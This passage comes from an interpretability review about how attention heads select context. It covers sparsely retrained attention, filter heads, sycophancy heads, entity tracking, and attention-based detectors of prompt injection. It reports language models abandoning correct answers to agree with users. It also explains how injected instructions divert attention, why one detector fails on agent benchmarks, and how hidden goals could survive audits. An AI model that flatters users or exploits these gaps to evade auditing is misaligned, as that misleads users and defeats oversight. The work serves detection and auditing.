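output at i = Σⱼ gateᵢⱼ Aᵢⱼ W_O W_V xⱼ

The logistic function σ turns a score into a probability between 0 and 1. Training minimises the expected number of open gates, on the condition that the model's prediction loss stays below a target. The pressure to close gates increases while the loss is under the target and eases when it goes over. The researchers also found that training was more stable with a penalty for deviating from the original model's predictions.

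Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so scores of 3, 1 and 0 give the same weights as scores of 0, −2 and −3. But each gate depends on the score itself, so the gates would open with probabilities of about 0.95, 0.73 and 0.50 for the first set and 0.50, 0.12 and 0.05 for the second. In a retrained model, the terms with a key bias, which cancel out in ordinary attention, therefore help to decide whether a head attends at all.

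The researchers retrained all of GPT-2's weights, and adjusted the larger OLMo-7B through a small set of added weights:

| | GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction loss before retraining | 3.48 | 2.25 |
| Target loss | 3.50 | 2.29 |
| Attention connections still active | 0.22% | 0.44% |

Both models ended within 0.01 of their targets. A loss increase of 0.02 means the model gives the correct next token about 2% less probability on average, and 0.04 means about 4% less. OLMo-7B also kept most of its performance on standard benchmarks. In GPT-2, which the researchers trained on 64-token passages, 0.22% amounts to fewer than ten connections per head per passage, so most heads move no information to most tokens.

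Fewer connections led to smaller circuits. The researchers looked for the smallest set of components that accounted for at least 90% of a model's preference for the correct answer over a wrong one. The retrained models needed up to four times fewer heads and up to a hundred times fewer connections between components. In attribution graphs, each edge passes through fewer heads, so it is practical to examine the scores of all the heads that matter. The researchers still have to explain those scores through feature pairs, so retraining reduces the work of QK attribution but doesn't replace it.

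The findings may not hold for the original model. The retrained model starts from the same weights and predicts almost as well, which the researchers take as a sign that much of the original attention was redundant. But the original may use its diffuse connections, and retraining may have taught the model a simpler method that gives the same answers. In that case, we would learn little about the original by explaining the simpler method.

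Hidden goals are a particularly hard case because the loss target is an average. Suppose a behaviour matters on one token in 10,000, and retraining raises the loss on those tokens by 5. The average loss rises by only 0.0005, a fortieth of the 0.02 that the researchers allowed for GPT-2. Retraining could therefore weaken or remove a rare, goal-driven behaviour without anyone noticing, and an auditor who studied the retrained model would miss a goal that the original model still has. GPT-2's short training passages are another reason for caution, since choosing what to attend to matters most in long contexts.

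One remedy is to use the retrained model only as a source of hypotheses. If an auditor found that a feature controlled a head's attention in the retrained model, they could suppress the corresponding feature in the original model and let attention patterns change. Another remedy is to deploy the retrained model, so that people study the same model they use. This would slightly reduce performance, and no one has yet shown that the loss stays small for models with much more than 7 billion parameters.

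### What the public tools do with attention

Most public tools still hold attention patterns fixed, including the *circuit-tracer* library, which many other projects build on. Its package page, *Attribution graphs and circuit tracing for language model interpretability*, lists two kinds of replacement, single-layer and cross-layer transcoders, and both replace only MLPs.

The main change came on 21 April 2026, when Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) announced the graphs with Lorsa nodes in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*. In the same post, they introduced a viewer for a small Python-code model that OpenAI had trained to have few non-zero weights. The viewer covers only the model's MLPs, and they advise caution in using it for research because nobody has fully validated it.

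| Tool | Date | Treatment of attention |
|---|---|---|
| *circuit-tracer* | 2025, updated April 2026 | Fixed |
| Neuronpedia's standard attribution graphs | 2025 | Fixed |
| Lorsa code and weights for Pythia-160M and Llama 3.1 8B | 2025 | A substitute with its own patterns, which the user must trace |
| CLT-Forge | 2026 | Fixed |
| Neuronpedia's graphs for Qwen3-1.7B with Lorsa nodes | April 2026 | Lists the feature pairs behind the substitute's attention |

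Draye and colleagues plan to extend CLT-Forge to explain attention, using sparse post-training. Users of that version would be studying retrained models, so they would need to check their findings on the original models.

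## Attention heads that choose context by an instruction or a criterion

An explanation of a substitute layer or a retrained model may not hold for the original model. Researchers can avoid this problem by intervening on the heads of an unmodified model, for example by replacing a head's query and recording where it then attends. Such experiments give direct evidence that queries can contain a selection criterion.

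In most of these experiments, the criterion comes from the prompt. If a user asks for the fruit in a list, the model has to select the fruit, and if the user asks for the vehicle, it has to select the vehicle. A hidden goal would have to be a lasting preference, which would affect what the model selects on many prompts, including prompts that give no reason for it. It might still act through the same heads.

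### Filtering a list

Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*, studied prompts that list some items and then ask for the one that meets a condition. One prompt lists "Bus, Peach, Scooter, Phone, Pen" and asks for the fruit. In Llama 3.3 70B, some heads in the middle layers attend from the last token to the right item. This alone doesn't show that their queries contain the condition, because an earlier layer could have marked the peach as the answer. The researchers therefore moved queries between prompts:

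1. Run the model on a source prompt that asks for the fruit in one list, and save a head's query at the last token.
2. Run it on a destination prompt that asks for the vehicle in another list, which also contains a fruit.
3. Run the destination prompt again with the saved query in place of the head's own.

In the second run the head attends to the vehicle, and in the third it attends to the fruit. The lists have no items in common, but the saved query might still represent the first answer, such as a plum, which is more like other fruit than like vehicles. To rule this out, the researchers also used source prompts that asked for a type of item missing from the list. The queries from these prompts still made the model choose the matching item in 80% of 512 tests.

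Moving the query of a single head rarely changed the model's answer, because other heads compensated, as they did in the Aunt Sally example. The researchers therefore trained a mask to select a small group of heads whose queries, moved together, would change the answer. For object categories it selected 79 heads, fewer than 2% of the total. The table gives the share of tests in which the model then ranked the item that met the source prompt's condition above everything else in the list:

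| Condition | Llama 3.3 70B | Gemma 2 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Object category | 0.863 | 0.824 |
| Person's profession | 0.836 | 0.770 |
| Person's nationality | 0.504 | 0.305 |
| Country of a landmark | 0.576 | 0.410 |
| Rhymes with a given word | 0.041 | 0.018 |

The researchers chose the heads using only object categories, so the other rows measure how well these heads work for new conditions. The queries also worked across languages. In Gemma 2 27B, moving them between prompts in English, Spanish, French, Hindi and Thai gave scores from 0.76 to 0.85. Adding the queries for two categories, such as fruit and vehicle, made Llama choose an item from either category in 65% of tests.

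The keys contain the properties that the condition refers to. When Sharma and colleagues moved the queries and also swapped the keys of the matching item and an unrelated one, Llama chose the unrelated item in 78% of tests. Its scores for nationality rose from 0.504 to 0.625 when the prompt first told it to recall the people's nationalities, which suggests the heads work better when earlier layers have added the relevant information to the items.

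Llama also depends on these heads to select items. Restricting the 79 heads to attend only to the start-of-text marker cut accuracy from 100% to 22.5%, while doing the same to 79 random heads left it at 99.6%. Counting the matching items depended much less on such heads. Accuracy stayed at 89.8%, so the model must have other ways to filter a list.

The researchers changed only the queries, so the change could affect the answer only through the heads' attention. This shows that an abstract condition in a few heads' queries can determine a model's answer. But the user supplied that condition, and the weights only had to contain a general procedure for applying it.

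### Marking items as the model reads them

When the question comes before the list, moving the queries has almost no effect. Sharma and colleagues suspected that the model then checks each item as it reads it and marks the ones that match. To test this, they replaced the activations on each item with those for the same word in a neutral text, which removed any mark. Accuracy fell to 46% when the question came first, but stayed at 96% when it came last.

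They also marked an item that was wrong for the original prompt as the answer. To do this, they replaced each item's activations with those from a run with a different question, chosen so that only the wrong item was the answer in its own run. The model consistently chose that item, even when the researchers also copied in early-layer activations at the end of the prompt from a run with yet another question.

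The two strategies can operate at the same time. Queries from prompts with the question first still had some effect on prompts with the question last (a score of 0.398). This helps with the dispute over "correct answer" features, which can't explain how a model chooses among options that come before the question, because a model could use marks in one order and filter heads in the other. However, the heads in that dispute were the ones that affected the answer most directly, and they may not be the ones that filter lists.

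An attribution graph with fixed attention would show more of the marking strategy than of the filter heads. This is an inference from how the graphs are built, since Sharma and colleagues did not make any. When the question comes last, the graph would have edges from "Peach" to the answer. It might also contain features for the requested category at the final position, but no edge would show that these features made the heads attend to the peach.

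If the question comes first, the mark could appear as a feature on "Peach". If an MLP made the comparison, this feature would have edges from the item and from the word "fruit" in the question, so a reader could see why the model marked "Peach". If an attention head made the comparison, as the concordance heads in Haiku do, the graph would not show it. In either case, the graph would not show how the mark affects later attention.

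A goal that acts as a lasting preference might be easier to find in an attribution graph than a criterion set by a question after a list. A model can't mark list items against a question it has not yet read, but a lasting preference is available from the first token. The model could therefore mark content as it reads, and those marks might have readable causes in the graph. But it could also apply the preference only at the final position, and the list experiments don't show which it would do.

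### Competing instructions

In a prompt injection attack, someone hides an instruction in data that a model has to process, such as an email, hoping the model will follow it instead of the user's instruction. Compared with selecting a fruit, selecting between these two instructions is closer to choosing whose wishes to serve.

Hung, Ko and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Tracker*, measured how strongly the last token attended to the original instruction. In Llama 3 8B, when the data contained an injected instruction, some heads shifted much of their attention from the original instruction to the injected one. Attack types that succeeded more often also drew more attention away from the original instruction.

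They turned this into a detector. To choose the heads, they generated 30 ordinary sentences and made a second version of each with an injected instruction. They kept a head only if its average attention to the original instruction in the clean versions, minus four standard deviations, was still higher than its average in the attacked versions plus four standard deviations. Only about 0.3% of the heads in Llama 3 8B met this criterion. If these heads pay little attention to the original instruction in a new prompt, the detector reports an attack.

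Across five models, the detector had an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00 on one public dataset and 0.97 to 0.99 on another. AUROC is the probability that the detector rates a random attack as more suspicious than a random harmless input, so a score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

These results don't show what caused the shift. A high score for the injected instruction would be enough to reduce the original instruction's weight, even if the original's score didn't change. Hung and colleagues also measured attention without changing it, so the shift might make the model follow the injected instruction, or it might result from a choice that earlier layers had already made. Moving queries between clean and attacked prompts, as in the list experiments, would help separate these possibilities.

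*Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection* (Kawasaki and Lee, October 2026) retested the detector on the same five models. The average AUROC was again 0.97 on one of the original datasets, but only 0.57 on tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which AI agents read long results from software tools.

The heads also behaved differently on AgentDojo. Kawasaki and Lee trained a classifier on the share of each head's attention that fell on the user's instruction. In the smallest model, Qwen2 1.5B, 42% of the heads paid more attention to the user's instruction during AgentDojo attacks. These heads had 27% of the classifier's total squared weight, compared with at most 3.6% for such heads on the other datasets. The original detector keeps only heads whose attention to the instruction falls, so it excludes them. When both methods were trained on the same AgentDojo examples, the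 new classifier averaged 0.94 across the five models, while the original method reached 0.62. These figures are rough because there were only 51 AgentDojo examples, and about a quarter of the Qwen heads did not shift in a consistent direction across resamples of the training data.

The prompt supplies both instructions, and the weights determine how much attention each receives. If a model had a lasting rule such as "favour the newest instruction", the same heads should shift in the same direction on every kind of text. They do not appear to do so in the AgentDojo results, so the shift seems to depend on the length or format of the text as well as on the instructions. The shift is therefore at best weak evidence of a lasting preference about whom to obey.

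### Heads involved in sycophantic answers

Sycophancy is a better candidate for a lasting preference. The user's opinion comes from the prompt, but the prompt usually contains no instruction to adopt it.

Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, gave models four-choice science questions in three versions. The first contained only the question, and the second added a user's opinion in favour of a wrong answer. The third swapped the labels of the correct option and a wrong one, which changed the right letter without any pressure from a user. They studied only questions that a model answered correctly in the first version and wrongly in the second, so the results concern how models come to agree with users, not how often they do.

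They then copied the activations at the last token of the plain version into the other two versions, one layer at a time, to see where this would restore the original answer. In Llama 3.1 8B, this worked from about layer 12 in the version with an opinion, but only from layer 17 in the version with swapped labels. So the opinion reaches the last position several layers before the model retrieves an answer.

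Copying the output of single heads revealed two groups. Early "opinion heads" had an effect only when the user had stated an opinion, while later "answer retrieval heads" had an effect in both versions. Disabling a few opinion heads removed most of the sycophancy and barely affected accuracy on plain questions. In Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B, more heads shared this role. Eight of the ten strongest opinion heads in Llama were also among the ten strongest on open questions without lettered options, so these heads don't just copy a letter.

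This sequence resembles the invented "please the user" example. The opinion reaches the last position, and later heads then retrieve the wrong option. Chen and colleagues describe this as biased retrieval. These experiments changed what the heads write, not their queries, so they don't show how much of the bias comes from a change in where the retrieval heads attend. A similar question remains about Haiku's use of a suggested answer to the cosine problem.

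Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, studied a different kind of pressure, where a user questions a correct answer without suggesting another. Gemma 3 4B abandoned 40.7% of its correct answers and Llama 3.2 3B abandoned 51.7%. They trained a simple classifier on each head's output to distinguish conversations where the model gave in from those where it did not. Only a few heads, mostly in the middle layers, yielded accurate classifiers. Shifting the outputs of such heads away from the sycophantic direction reduced the share of correct answers abandoned to 34.4% for Gemma and 25.0% for Llama.

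These heads also paid more attention than other heads to the user's expression of doubt. This suggests that they choose context by a criterion, but the researchers only compared attention patterns, and their intervention changed what the heads wrote, not where they attended.

A user's stated opinion and a challenge such as "Are you sure?" seem to influence the model through different heads. Chen and colleagues found that a stated opinion used the same heads however the user phrased it, while a challenge involved a distinct set that suppressed the model's original answer. Disabling the opinion heads would therefore leave another route to sycophancy intact. This is evidence against a single preference located in one group of heads, although one preference could act through several groups.

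Something in the weights must persist across these prompts, because the same behaviour appears with many questions and phrasings, but it need not be a goal of pleasing the user. The model might instead treat the user's statement as evidence. Telling Llama 3.2 to stay truthful raised its accuracy after a challenge from 37.2% to 48.2%, almost as much as steering the heads (49.3%), though it also improved the model's first answers. So the disposition is easy to weaken, but this doesn't rule out a goal of pleasing the user, because a model with that goal would also follow the instruction. As with Haiku's hint, a more informative test would be to attribute the same wrong answer to a stranger instead of the user.

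### Tracking objects as they move

In entity tracking, a model reads which objects are in which boxes, then changes such as "Remove the jar from Box 2", and then has to name the contents of one box. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, trained simple classifiers on the activations of CodeLlama 13B at the last token. The classifiers predicted whether an object was in the box the question asked about with nearly 90% accuracy (chance was about 50%), but predicted which box each object was in with less than 30% accuracy (chance was about 12%). The model therefore seems to gather the information it needs once the question names a box, without keeping a full record of all the boxes.

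For prompts in which someone adds objects to a box, the researchers traced a chain of attention heads. Near the end of the chain, one group attends to the box number in the question and passes on the position of the right object, and another attends to that object and raises its probability. The box number is a criterion from the prompt, much like "fruit" in the list experiments. *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (2026) reports that changing the internal identifier that links an object to its place redirected attention to the corresponding object and changed the logits to match, although the details differed between model families.

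Tang and colleagues found that the model handles removal differently, by putting a "removed" mark on the object's token. Erasing the mark made the object reappear in the model's answers. The classifiers could also read the removal from the box number, but erasing it there had no effect, so the model doesn't necessarily use every signal that researchers can read.

The mark applies to the object regardless of the box, so the researchers predicted unusual mistakes. For example, if a hat is in Box 3 and the text says to remove the hat from Box 0, the model should leave the hat out of its answer about Box 3. This happened in 84% of tests with CodeLlama 13B and 49% with Llama 3.1 70B. Erasing the mark at one layer corrected 66% of these mistakes in CodeLlama and 59% in Llama. The researchers didn't find the components that read the mark, so it is unclear whether the mark acts through attention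 scores.

Entity tracking involves no lasting preference, but it shows how a reasonable description of a criterion can be wrong. "Objects removed from this box" fit the model's behaviour in the original tests only because each object appeared in a single box. A label such as "content the user would like" might fail in a similar way, and only prompts for which the label and its alternatives predict different behaviour would reveal this.

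### What a criterion from the prompt says about a lasting preference

The list experiments are relevant to lasting preferences mainly because they show a mechanism that such preferences could use. The same queries could also carry a condition set by a goal. The mechanism is probably common, since Sharma and colleagues found filter heads in models from two families, with 8 to 70 billion parameters, but that doesn't make it likely that a model uses it for a goal of its own.

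Moving queries between prompts would also miss a preference that is always active. Suppose a preference adds 2 to the attention score of favourable content on every prompt. The source and destination queries would both contain it, so replacing one with the other would not change it. The method detects only what differs between two prompts. It could find a goal that is active on only one of them, but the researcher would have to know what activates that goal. Training the mask that selects the heads similarly requires a known target answer.

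Researchers could look for a constant preference by comparing a model from before the training that may have created it with one from after. Copying queries from the later model into the earlier one might transfer the preference, provided that training had not changed the meaning of the directions too much. This method would miss a preference stored in the matrix that produces the keys. To look for that, they could change the content at one position and measure how much attention the position receives, as Lee and colleagues do by comparing keys.

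The studies of filter heads, injected instructions, sycophancy and entity tracking did not examine models trained to pursue a hidden goal, so they do not show such a goal acting mainly through attention. The refusal feature in Haiku comes closer because it acted through queries, but its effect looked more like interference than the pursuit of a goal. A more direct test would be to take the model trained to please reward models, suppress its bias features only where heads compute their queries, and measure how much of the biased behaviour disappears.
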